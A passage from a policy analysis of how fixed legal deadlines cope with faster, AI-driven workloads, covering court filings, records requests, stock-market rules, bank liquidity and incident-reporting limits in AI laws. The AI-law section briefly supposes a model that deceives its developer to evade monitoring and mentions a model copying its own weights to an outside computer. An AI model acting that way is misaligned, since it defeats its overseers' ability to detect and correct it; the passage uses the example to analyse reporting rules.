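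The flagged complaints look more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among free-form cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference in win rates was too small to mean much.

AI may be adding citations without the facts a judge needs, or encouraging people to bring weak cases. The flagged complaints also came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before, and beginners might lose more often even without AI. Many recent cases were still open, so the figures overrepresent cases that ended quickly.

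### Do the courts have more work?

The total number of federal civil cases rose by only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers fell slightly. Judges therefore have about as many cases as before, but more of them come from people who don't know the procedure. Of the flagged free-form cases that had ended, 48% ended before the defendant answered the complaint, compared with 39% of the others. Ending early could save time, but someone at the court still has to read a complaint full of citations and check them. Cohen-Sasson did not measure how long cases took or how many hours judges spent on them.

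Federal judges have no general deadline for deciding a civil case, so overloading them would lead to longer waits but not necessarily to missed deadlines. A fixed limit does put pressure on the defendant, who usually has 21 days to respond to the complaint and may have to pay a lawyer to meet that deadline, even if the complaint took only an afternoon to write.

### American records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives federal records offices 20 business days to respond to a request. The Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2026) reports a record 1,707,197 requests that year, 13.7% more than the year before. Agencies also processed a record number, but about 72,000 fewer than they received. Appeals against their decisions rose by 59%. The summary gives no cause for the increase in requests or appeals.

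The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes the subcommittee's early 2026 survey of 193 current and recent records staff. Of these, 46% had received requests that they believed AI had generated, and half didn't know whether they had. Among those who had, 58% thought that AI accounted for no more than a tenth of their requests. They judged mainly by odd wording and by speed. One respondent described getting 100 requests within seconds, but simple scripts could send requests that fast long before chatbots existed.

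Staff may be missing many AI-written requests. David Cuillier of the University of Florida, a member of the subcommittee, concluded that AI had written at least part of 29% or more of the requests to the Education Department in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025 (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests*, 2026). That figure covers one department in one month and may not be typical.

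The Education Department also took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But it had lost 54% of its records staff, which would have been enough to create a backlog even without the requests made using AI. Suppose the department could just keep up with 100 requests a week before the cuts. With 46% of the staff, it could answer 46. If nobody had used AI, and none of those people had written a request by themselves, it would still have received 71.

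Other agencies have had similar losses. The FOIA Advisory Committee reports that the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs each lost 39% of their records staff, and that backlogs across the government grew by 27%. One agency now tells people in its first letter that it needs 12 months. Staff losses this large would make the effect of AI on deadlines hard to detect, even with much better data on who used AI.

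Local offices, by contrast, get requests from several companies that collect records from thousands of public bodies and use AI to find sales opportunities in them, such as a town whose software contract is about to end. Newsroom America reports that two of these companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. If it does so every working day, it alone sends about 2.5 million a year, more than all federal agencies receive.

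The town clerk in Panton, Vermont, population 660, handles records requests along with the budget, bills and tax disputes. One company, SmartProcure, used to send a request about once a year and now sends one every quarter, and requests from other companies arrive at least monthly. AI has made these records more valuable to the companies, whether or not they also use it to write the requests. A ban on AI-written requests would therefore do little to reduce the clerk's workload.

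Some offices have hired more staff, which Panton can hardly do. Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reports that Chautauqua County in New York blamed AI when it sought another paralegal at a cost of $105,982.

### Better compliance in Britain?

British public bodies generally have 20 working days to answer an information request. Government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, according to the blog post *Asking for more* (2026), which says AI is probably one of the causes. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates these requests, also says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that increased use of AI "may explain" the rise.

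The next official figures, *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), show that central government bodies received 10% fewer requests in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, entirely because of a fall at the National Archives. The Archives had been receiving a large number of requests after it began taking over millions of old military service records. The share of requests answered on time across central government rose from 76% to 89%, but the Archives' delays had lowered the earlier average.

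In the main government departments, requests rose by about 2%, far less than the earlier jump of 21%, and the share answered on time fell from 91% to 88%. If AI caused much of the increase in 2025, its effect was no longer growing as fast.

Councils can cope with growth of this size. Lincolnshire County Council answered 83% of requests on time, just below its 85% target, despite an 18% increase in requests that it partly blamed on AI, according to *Council says AI behind increase in FOI requests*. Bristol's requests rose by a similar proportion between spring 2025 and spring 2026, from 640 to 756. The share it answered on time still rose from 71% (Bristol City Council, *Freedom of information compliance statistics 2025 to 2026*) to 91% (Bristol City Council, *Freedom of information compliance statistics 2026 to 2027*), so other changes must have outweighed the extra requests.

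These percentages can hide long waits, because the 20 working days start again when an authority has to ask what a request means, as mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) explains. If an official asks on day 15, the requester replies immediately, and the answer arrives 20 working days later, it counts as on time even though the requester has waited seven weeks. Practitioners told the ICO that AI-written requests tend to be long and hard to interpret, so authorities may have to ask for clarification more often.

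The ICO advises authorities that a request is still valid if AI wrote it, or even if it cites cases that don't exist. But authorities can refuse requests that are repetitive, too expensive to answer or meant only to disrupt their work.

### When the deadline passes

A missed deadline can have very different consequences, depending on the law.

| Decision | If the time limit runs out |
|---|---|
| US federal records request (20 business days) | The requester may sue |
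| Federal rule with an ordinary deadline | People harmed by the delay may sue |
| First human trial of a drug in the US (30 days) | The trial may begin |
| New chemical in the US (90 days) | The company has to keep waiting |
| Certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste, under a 1984 US law | The law bans them |

Edwards, writing about the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, called rulemaking deadlines "essentially nonbinding" because an agency that can show it is working on a rule has little to fear. Wu gives deadlines somewhat more credit because they make delay much easier to prove. Without one, a person harmed by the wait has to convince a court that it is unreasonable, and judges consider the agency's other work and limited resources.

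A plaintiff who wins such a case usually gets a new deadline. The court can order the agency to act, and perhaps to report on its progress, but it won't write the rule. It can also allow more time if the agency is acting in good faith and can't possibly finish. Judges have very rarely fined agencies or officials for defying orders. Even so, Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines are completed modestly faster, by around 100 days on average, according to Wu.

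Lawsuits are a poor remedy for an overloaded records office. A court can order the office to answer one person sooner, but the order doesn't add staff, so somebody else waits longer. People who can afford a lawyer benefit most. AI may make it easier for others to sue, but then officials will spend more time on lawsuits. A staff member surveyed by the FOIA Advisory Committee already described a growing backlog that produced "a steady litigation caseload".

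In Britain, an unhappy requester normally asks the authority to review its own decision, then complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and finally goes to a tribunal. Reaching the tribunal takes about a year, a witness told a UK parliamentary committee, and a journalist's story may no longer be newsworthy by then.

Some agencies have set short deadlines for requesters instead. National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the U.S. Energy Department found 92,823 pages that might answer one request. The department gave the requester three business days to clarify the request, or it would treat the request as withdrawn. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Dismantling FOIA* reports that the department also announced it would close all pending requests from before October 2024 unless the requesters asked it not to. The department could therefore close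 a request many months after its own 20-day limit had passed, without answering it, because the requester had not seen the announcement.

### Drugs, chemicals and waste

In product reviews, what happens when an agency misses a deadline can matter more than how long the deadline is. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to review a new chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Until 2016, a company could start production if the EPA did nothing in that time. Congress changed the law that year, and companies now have to wait for a decision. A drug company, by contrast, may still begin a trial if its regulator does nothing for 30 days.

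Too many applications would therefore put trial patients at risk, but would mostly just delay chemical companies. This is still hypothetical, because the evidence of more filings comes from courts and records offices.

The 1984 waste law required the EPA to write rules on certain disposal methods and would ban those methods if it didn't. The threat of a ban gave waste companies a strong reason to help the agency finish. Wu also mentions a law that withheld part of some Transportation Department offices' budgets until they issued a rule. That might work on an office that is stalling, but an understaffed office will fall further behind if it loses money.

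### Caps on submissions

Academic organisations have more freedom to turn work away. In 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review. In 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month, as Naito notes. The U.S. National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has capped the number of grant applications a researcher may submit each year.

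STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for 2027. Its public list still had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. The cap may have prevented an even larger increase, but it does little to limit the total when many people submit one paper each.

A cap per person would have the same weakness in court. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79% of the flagged free-form complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample. A limit such as three lawsuits a year would hardly affect them. People also have a much stronger claim to a hearing in court than to a place at a conference. Caps would suit bulk records requests better because a few companies send so many, though a company could try to get around a cap by using different names.

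### Separating the filing date from the queue

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* proposal aims to limit the work that reaches reviewers without excluding anyone. The office first scores each submission on features that software can count. A patent application with three claims and ten pages would score low, and one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references would score high. The office then admits only as much work as its reviewers can handle. Anyone can still exceed the cap, for example by accepting a waiting time tied to their identity.

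The legal filing date would not depend on when the review starts. This matters for patents because an earlier filing date can decide which of two inventors gets the patent. A company that uses AI to write fifty applications in a day could secure fifty filing dates, but it couldn't make everyone else wait while examiners read them all. Naito argues that a right to submit something doesn't include a right to have it processed immediately.

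Slowing the growth in workload can help more than a one-time increase in capacity. Doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year, but by five years if a cap reduces that growth to 15%.

Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time. Naito's simulations suggest that it would delay overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. But the simulations use assumed numbers, not data from a real office, and the advantage disappears in most runs if the scheme's effect on the workload fades within about six years.

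The scheme fits patents better than records requests. A long patent application takes a long time to read, but a one-sentence records request can make an official check 92,823 pages. The score would have to include the size of the search results, which the office learns only after doing some of the work.

The cap also conflicts with fixed response deadlines. If the 20 days run from the day a request arrives, any request that waits a month outside the cap is already late. If they run from the day the office admits the request, the office could meet every deadline while people wait a year. Requesters would then need some other protection, such as a limit on the time before admission, but an understaffed office might be unable to meet that limit too.

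## What did financial regulators do when trading and bank runs sped up?

Stock exchanges had to handle machine-speed submissions long before records offices did. By 2005 computers were sending and cancelling orders faster than people could read them, and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had to decide how much delay its new trading rules would allow. Ordinary trading programs, phones and social media caused most of the later speedups in finance, and modern AI contributed little. The history is therefore long enough to show what happened to the time limits regulators set.

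### One second in 2005

An American share can currently trade on 17 exchanges. Rule 611, the core of a package of rules called Regulation NMS, broadly bars an exchange or broker from filling an order at a worse price than the best price displayed on another exchange. If one exchange offers a share at $50.00, another normally can't fill a buy order at $50.01.

Prices can change while an order is on its way, so the rule makes an exception for a trade whose price would have been acceptable at some point in the previous second. If the first exchange cut its asking price from $50.01 to $50.00 at noon, the second exchange could still sell at $50.01 until one second after noon. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the commission thought in 2005 that policing prices at shorter intervals would cost trading firms more than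 it was worth.

That estimate was soon out of date. By 2016 Nasdaq's system took 40 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process an order, so it could have processed 25,000 in a row in one second. Hudson River Trading used SEC data to show that traders cancelled or completed over 20% of displayed orders in large stocks within one millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Both figures come from letters cited in the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016). An exception meant for flickering prices now covered price changes that a computer had ample time to notice.

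The SEC never shortened the exception's one-second window, but brokers' separate duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers limited the damage. The SEC warned in 2005 that a broker couldn't use the exception to ignore a better price if experience showed that the customer could probably get it. As computers made more prices reachable, this duty became more demanding without an amendment.

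### What counts as immediate?

Rule 611 protects a displayed price only if the exchange responds to orders "immediately". In 2005 an electronic exchange often took about one second to respond, and a trading floor staffed by people took about fifteen seconds. Some firms asked the SEC to write a time limit into the definition, suggesting limits from one second down to a quarter of a second. The SEC declined because a specific number might "become obsolete as systems improve over time".

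But the SEC also explained that "immediate" ruled out any deliberate delay, however short. This effectively set a time limit of zero for deliberate delays, which caused trouble ten years later.

In 2015 a trading company called IEX applied to become an exchange. IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update its prices before the fastest traders can take advantage of a change elsewhere. Under the 2005 explanation, IEX's prices would not have been protected. The Chicago Stock Exchange's prices were protected, even though orders from New Jersey, where the major exchanges keep their computers, took three to four milliseconds to get there, about ten times IEX's delay. The SEC considered this difference in treatment inequitable.

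In March 2016 the SEC suggested that deliberate delays of less than one millisecond in access to an exchange's prices might be acceptable. Nasdaq objected that such a standard would become obsolete "at faster and faster rates", and Hudson River Trading thought it was already obsolete. The final interpretation, issued in June, contains no number. It allows a delay too short to impair "fair and efficient access" to the prices. In separate guidance, the SEC staff advised that any delay under a millisecond meets this test. The SEC also promised a study of the effects within two years.

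The number still exists, but the staff can revise their guidance much more easily than the commission can amend a rule. The change took three months from proposal to final interpretation, whereas the federal courts took fifteen years to drop the three extra days allowed after electronic service. IEX's pending application probably helped speed up the change.

Hudson River Trading rightly pointed out that a millisecond was more than ten times the response time of most exchanges. The SEC accepted that the fastest traders might notice the delay, but it compared the delay with the time orders already spent travelling between exchanges. This comparison should remain useful for longer than one based on computer speeds, because faster software can't shorten the distance between Chicago and New Jersey. The SEC also kept the power to review each exchange's proposed delay individually, so it could still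 reject a short delay that treated some traders unfairly.

### A proposal to repeal the rule

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, including its one-second exception, and received about 1,200 comments. The exception still applies while the SEC decides. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the SEC's trading director expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

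The SEC argues that speed has made the whole rule unnecessary. In 2005 the links between exchanges were often slow or missing, but brokers' computers can now search all the exchanges for the best price. The agency also blames the rule for part of the race to trade faster. To comply, firms need a connection to almost every exchange, and the fastest firms profit from tiny differences in timing between exchanges.

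The SEC expects repealing the rule to bring benefits of $54.2 million to $77.0 million a year. It admits that some small investors could get worse prices on their orders, though it doesn't expect a significant change on average. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wants to keep the rule, and five senators argue that repeal would raise costs for small investors.

Faster markets can't be the only reason for the proposal, because Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005, when the links were still slow. But for supporters of the original rule, the speedup raises the question of whether brokers still need the rule to find good prices. Shortening the exception wouldn't settle that question.

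### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The one-second exception was at worst a loophole, but fast trading could also damage the whole market before anyone could intervene. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes, already down, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

One investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, when traders were nervous and buyers were scarce. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that the disruption spread to other markets "within minutes". Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's public prices for 1,665 securities were running 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

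The stock market already had automatic "circuit breakers", introduced after the crash of 1987, but they didn't halt trading that day. The first one required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that breaker no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came around 2:45.

A different automatic pause appears to have worked. When futures prices dropped too fast, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system stopped trading in the affected contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. One case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But an official could not have studied the situation and decided what to do in five seconds, so only an automatic rule could have stopped trading in time.

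### How a price starts a pause

The SEC approved new trading pauses for individual large-company shares on June 10, five weeks after the crash. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with a system called Limit Up/Limit Down, which also blocks trades at extreme prices. At the same time, they lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market.

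| Price movement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 5% from the recent average, for large-company shares above $3 | No trades beyond that price, then a possible 5-minute pause |
| 10% from the recent average, for most other shares above $3 | The same |
| 20% from the recent average, for shares from $0.75 to $3 | The same |
| S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
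| S&P 500 falls 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | All share trading stops for the rest of the day |

The "recent average" covers the preceding five minutes. Many shares have wider limits near the end of the day, and the two 15-minute stops apply only before 3:25 p.m.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes. Nobody can sell them below $95. If sellers offer shares at $95 and nobody buys them within 15 seconds, trading in that company stops for five minutes. The price movement is a *trigger*, an event or measured value that starts a duty without a date or an official's decision.

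This makes the pause start sooner when trading speeds up. If computers drove the price down ten times faster, it would reach $95 ten times sooner. The pause always lasts five minutes, which is sensible because people still need time to read the news, check for errors and decide whether to buy.

A slow decline may never trigger the pause. A share that loses 1% every five minutes will be down 11% after an hour, but the average falls too, so the price is never 5% below it. The rule is designed for sudden moves and does not protect investors from gradual losses like this one.

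Pauses can also interfere with each other. On August 24, 2015, Limit Up/Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it owns, so traders struggled to price funds when some of those shares weren't trading. A pause gives investors time to reconsider, but they may still want to sell. The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On one of those days, March 16, the S&P 500 still finished 12% down.

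### Thirty days of cash

Bank rules contain a much longer period. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, where banking regulators from major economies agree on common standards, created the *liquidity coverage ratio*:

ratio = liquid assets ÷ expected net outflow over 30 days of stress

The Basel standard normally requires a bank's liquid assets to be at least 100% of the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of trouble. Liquid assets are cash and things the bank can quickly turn into cash, such as government bonds. The standard assumes that within 30 days, managers and supervisors can fix the bank's problems or close it in an orderly way.

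Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had much less time. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, 2023, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*. The Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, reports that SVB's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed SVB on March 10.

Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled about 85% of SVB's deposits. Much of SVB's funding came from companies' uninsured deposits. The Basel standard assumes that at most 40% of such deposits will be withdrawn within 30 days, unless the depositors are financial firms.

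SVB was exempt from the ratio, so its failure didn't test the ratio directly. In its review, the Federal Reserve estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Complying would have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets and might have led it to notice its problems sooner. But even a bank that met the requirement exactly would have run out of cash if customers had withdrawn 85% of its deposits.

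Shortening the 30-day requirement to two or five days could, by itself, make banks less safe. If a bank expects to lose $1 billion a day, a 30-day requirement makes it hold $30 billion, while a five-day requirement makes it hold only $5 billion. A bank with the larger reserve can also use all of it on the first day if necessary. To prepare banks for faster runs, regulators need to assume that more money will leave, or make it easier to turn assets into cash overnight. The 30-day figure is most misleading when it is used to estimate how long supervisors will have to act.

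### What have bank regulators changed?

Regulators' immediate response was an emergency loan programme. Banks could borrow for up to a year against government-backed bonds at face value, even if the bonds would have sold for less (Federal Reserve, 2023). The programme came too late for SVB, but it let other banks raise cash without selling bonds at a loss.

In January 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, suggested also requiring banks to be able to cover five days of severe outflows. Banks could have counted both their liquid assets and their capacity to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The five-day test would have avoided the problem with a shorter period because it assumed a much faster run and would have applied in addition to the 30-day test. But the Biden administration's attempts to reform liquidity rules failed, according to Fine Day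 Radio's *Treasury Department Plans Major Changes to Bank Lending Rules*.

In February 2026, the agencies withdrew staff answers to questions about the liquidity coverage ratio, but they emphasised that the ratio itself hadn't changed (Orrick's *Prudential regulators rescind liquidity coverage ratio FAQs* (2026)). In March, Treasury and Federal Reserve officials called liquidity "the next big-ticket item" for reform, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026).

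US regulators' plans centre on the *discount window*, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks. A bank can hand over collateral, such as the paperwork for its business loans, before it needs money. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the Treasury wants the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) to give limited credit for what a bank could borrow against this collateral. In October, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) predicted that the change would come soon.

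Valuing a bank's loans in advance could help in a fast run. Valuing thousands of business loans in one night is hard, but the Federal Reserve could lend within hours against loans it has already valued. SVB had little collateral ready at the discount window and hadn't recently tested its ability to borrow there. Travis Hill, who chairs the agency that insures bank deposits, also pointed out that SVB showed banks can't always sell securities fast enough (*FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026)).

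The danger is that banks will hold less cash and then hesitate to borrow. In *Liquidity Resiliency, Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledges that banks avoid the discount window because investors see borrowing there as a sign of weakness. Bowman also complains that banks treat their liquid assets as an "unusable buffer", because spending them could push their liquidity ratio below 100%. Much of the argument for reform is about letting banks lend more in normal times, and Bowman doesn't propose a shorter horizon. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Jefferson* that the Federal Reserve was modernising the discount window by September, but Hill had said in June that the problem of stigma remained unsolved.

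### Why were shares easier to fix?

The SEC approved its first new trading pauses five weeks after the flash crash, while the liquidity ratio's 30-day horizon was still in place more than three years after SVB failed. One reason is that the SEC oversees all the stock exchanges, so it could approve pauses that covered all of them. A pause at only one exchange would have sent sellers to the others. The SEC had to work with the CFTC on the investigation, but the two agencies published a preliminary report within twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). By contrast, three federal agencies share responsibility for the American liquidity ratio, which also follows an international standard.

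Authority over software flaws is even more scattered. CISA's patch deadlines don't bind private companies, though attackers may reach them through the same flaw. Records requests go to thousands of local offices, and no single regulator could set the same limit on bulk requests for Panton's town clerk and the federal Education Department.

The flash crash investigators also had unusually good data. They knew the best prices on each exchange for more than 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), so they could work out which price moved first. English councils, by contrast, can't count the objections that AI has written. A company that discovers a break-in may not know whether the intruder arrived an hour or a month ago, so it can't easily tell whether a shorter patch deadline would have helped.

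Stock market regulators' most unusual advantage was the power to stop everyone trading at once. CISA can tell an agency to disconnect a computer, but it can't make attackers wait while the agency installs a patch. A records office could refuse new requests for a month, but this would harm people with a legal right to an answer. Bank regulators can stop withdrawals by closing a bank, but this can frighten depositors elsewhere, and regulators closed another bank, Signature, two days after SVB. Pausing trading in a share for five minutes does much less harm, because most investors can wait that long and all of them keep their shares.

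## Do the deadlines in AI laws fit the pace of AI development?

In 2005 the SEC refused to put a fixed time limit in its definition of "immediately", because exchanges would keep getting faster. The lawmakers who began regulating the most capable AI models twenty years later had even more reason to expect a speedup, but they set many fixed time limits. An AI developer may have 15 days or 72 hours to report an accident, and usually must review its safety plan within a year. Some of the texts also impose duties that apply when something important changes, whatever the date.

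### The limits for reporting an incident

The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *High-risk systems* do sensitive work, such as screening job applicants or checking credit, or serve as safety parts of products like medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the time limits for reporting incidents with these systems. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", for which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets specific deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary.

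Three American states regulate *frontier models*, which they define as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027.

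| Text | Time limit for reporting | The limit runs from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | Awareness of the incident |
| EU Code, most powerful models | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious security breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved |
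| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Deciding that an incident happened, or knowing enough to reasonably believe it |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened |

All three states also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

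Article 73 probably takes its limits from the EU's rules for medical devices, which already had limits of 2, 10 and 15 days. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, while SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill that the governor vetoed, allowed 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the 72-hour limit "aggressive" and lists the change to 15 days among the differences between the two bills. In SB 53's findings, the legislature stresses timely reporting but does not explain why 15 days is timely.

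*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that the governor's amendments brought the New York law closer to California's. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the reporting limit as still a "marked departure". The two states regulate many of the same companies and define an incident in the same words, so the fivefold difference between their limits can't reflect a difference in how long an investigation takes.

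### When does the time start to run?

The last column of the table can matter more than the number of days. The public has to wait for:

delay = time to discovery + time to report

Suppose that on June 1 a model inside a company starts deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. On July 31 an engineer notices a strange gap in the logs. The company investigates for two weeks and confirms the deception on August 14.

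If the gap in the logs is enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the company must report by August 3 in New York and Illinois. California's limit starts when the company "discovers" the incident. The report is due on August 15 if that means noticing the gap, or on August 29 if it means confirming the deception. These dates are 63, 75 and 89 days after the deception began. If the engineer had noticed the gap on June 6 instead, the report would have been due in California by July 5, 34 days after the deception began, even under the reading that allows the company the most time. Better monitoring would therefore save far more time than shortening the limit from 15 days to 72 hours.

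The wording still accounts for 14 of those days. The states count deception as an incident only if it shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, which a company could debate internally for weeks. The reasonable-belief test leaves less room for such debate. New York's law is slightly ambiguous because it also mentions 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred, and a company might argue that it hadn't determined anything yet. The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two events counts. Illinois avoided this problem by leaving out the determination.

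SB 53's 15-day limit runs from the discovery of an incident, though an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as running from the incident itself, which would be much stricter. A limit that ran from the incident would be unfair to a company that had no means of knowing about it, but would give companies a strong reason to look for incidents.

### Harm that starts the clock too late

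Under the three state laws, the definition of an incident can postpone the reporting deadline by months. *Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. All three laws treat the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies the weights in January and nobody is harmed until October, the reporting period starts in October at the earliest. Property damage would also start it, but the threshold is a billion dollars.

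Under the Code, the theft itself counts as a serious security breach, and so does a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. The developer has five days to report it after becoming aware of its model's involvement. In this example, if the developer noticed the theft promptly, the reports required by California within 15 days and by New York within 72 hours would both be due about nine months later than the Code's. A company can tell the authorities sooner than the law requires, and probably would if it wanted help catching the thief.

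The EU texts also deal better with uncertainty about what caused the harm. A provider of a high-risk system must report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with 15 days as the outer limit. If AI tools cut an investigation from ten days to two, the report is due eight days sooner without any change to the law. Brokers' duty to find good prices became stricter in a similar way when computers improved.

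The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would treat even an indirect link between an AI system and harm as sufficient, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, for example when harm follows from a system's incorrect medical analysis. This would cover more incidents, but a company may not hear about a patient whom its software harmed indirectly. Article 73 partly addresses this by also counting the time limit, "where applicable", from the day the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit may therefore start when a hospital learns of an incident, before the software maker knows about it.

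Signatories of the Code must also search for incidents, for instance in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users to report them. The American states accept reports from the public too. These measures help companies and regulators discover incidents sooner, which reporting deadlines don't do directly.

### How often must developers look again?

The laws also set intervals for reviewing a company's *safety framework*, its plan for finding out whether its models are dangerous and deciding what to do if they are. In the states, only developers with revenues above $500 million a year must publish and review one. Illinois's framework duties don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

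| Text | Duty or right | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reassess the safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |
| EU Code | Update the safety report on each of the company's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | Within 2 weeks |
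| EU AI Act | Ask the Commission to reconsider a model's classification | No sooner than 6 months after the decision |
| All three states | Review the safety framework | At least once a year |
| All three states | Publish an important change to the framework | Within 30 days |
| California | Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
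| New York and Illinois | The same | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Illinois | Hire an outside auditor | Yearly from 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 52* contains the two time limits on classification. The two-week limit starts when a model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever happens first. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training ends. Most of the other limits start only after the event that triggers them has happened.

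The state laws give developers 30 days to publish a change to their frameworks. A developer could therefore weaken a safeguard on March 1, release a model under the changed framework on March 10, and publish the change and its reasons on March 31. The laws also require a report on a new model at release, including a summary of the risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner. But the developer can publish that report at the moment of release, leaving officials no time to test the model first. Under the Code, developers must send the EU's AI Office an updated framework within five business days.

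### How much changes in a year?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. In 2025 METR reported that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its method in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

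In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It did not convert this into a new doubling time for task length, but a doubling time of 4.3 months would fall to 2.15 months if progress became twice as fast.

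Earlier, the growth between two reviews came out as 2 to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time. Applied to these rates, the formula gives:

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 2.15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |

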